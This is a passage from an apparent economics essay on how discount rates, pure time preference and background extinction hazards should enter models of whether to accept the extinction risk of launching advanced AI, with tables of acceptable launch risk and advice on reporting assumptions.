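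Economists can also use an overtaking comparison, which needs no discount rate. They add up expected welfare under each plan until some date and prefer the plan that eventually moves ahead and stays there. If a singularity carries a 1% extinction risk, γ is 2, and there is no background hazard, the singularity leads for the first 714 years, and then refusing it moves ahead permanently. A smaller risk only delays the change. With γ at 1 and AI growth of 10%, the same method favours AI at any risk below 80%. The method therefore avoids the need to choose a convenient ρ, but makes the choice of γ even more important.

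### Whether 0.1% is too small to matter

Correcting the double count is worth the effort only if 0.1% matters beside a discount rate of 2%. The next table shows the effect for the singularity, with γ at 2, v at 6 and growth of 2%. The last column adds a duplicate AI hazard of 0.1% to the natural hazard.

| Impatience | Where the value comes from | Natural hazard only | All of Ord's non-AI hazards | Natural hazard plus a 0.1% duplicate |
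|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Economists' most common answer | 0.0008% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.075% | Philosophers' median | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | Economists' median | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 1.1% | Economists' mean | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 2% | Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation | 7.1% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The reply is right for models with substantial impatience. At a pure time preference rate of 2%, the double-counted risk raises the cutoff only from 7.1% to 7.3%, as do all of Ord's non-AI hazards. That change is far smaller than the uncertainty about γ. But at the economists' median rate of 0.5%, the double-counted risk raises the cutoff by about a seventh.

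The comparison with 2% fails for a planner who rejects impatience, as Stern did. If only natural hazards remain, counting extinction risk twice makes the acceptable risk more than 800 times too high. If Ord is right about the other man-made dangers, double counting roughly doubles the acceptable risk. The comparison is also misleading when the 2% is a discount rate on money, since Stern's entire discount rate on welfare was 0.1%.

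A modeller who uses Stern's ethics to defend a low ρ therefore can't dismiss an error of 0.1 points as small. Extinction also remains important under substantial impatience. At a discount rate of 1.1% a year, a steady flow of welfare is still worth 91 years of that flow, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of almost a year of everyone's welfare.

### How to report the discount rate

Modellers can prevent most of these errors by listing every extinction hazard they have in mind before choosing ρ. For each hazard, readers need to know its size, source and duration, whether it would end all welfare, and whether the decision under study could change it.

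Each hazard then gets one place in the model. Asteroids belong in the background hazard, which applies with or without AI. So does nuclear war, unless the modeller thinks AI would change its likelihood, in which case the worlds with and without AI need different rates. A pandemic that someone could engineer only with AI's help belongs in the AI term. A one-time danger at launch needs a single probability, while a danger that continues after launch needs a yearly hazard that applies only in the world with AI.

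Parfit thought that even the background risk should enter the calculation directly, as a chance that the benefits never arrive, rather than through the discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek consider this partly a dispute about words, since the arithmetic is the same. Parfit's method is safer for published models because, if the survival probability S(t) contains every hazard, the remaining discount factor contains only impatience, and a later modeller can copy it without accidentally including a hazard.

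Modellers should state the discount rate for impatience separately and justify it. Calling a rate "standard in the literature" is not enough, because some published rates represent extinction risk, some are inferred from saving and some mix the two. A modeller who appeals to special obligations should also explain why the weight on later generations keeps falling forever.

Finally, the results should appear at several values of impatience, including zero, and at more than one background hazard and γ. For the singularity example, a short statement would be enough:

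We set impatience at 0.5% a year, the median in a survey of economists, and assume that none of it reflects extinction risk. The background hazard is 0.077% a year, from Ord's 2020 estimates without AI, and AI does not change it. AI adds only a one-time risk at launch. Population is constant, ordinary growth is 2%, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable launch risk is 3.2%. It falls to 0.5% without impatience, and to 0.0008% if the background hazard is also limited to natural risks. With γ at 3, the three figures are 1.0%, 0.15% and 0.0002%.
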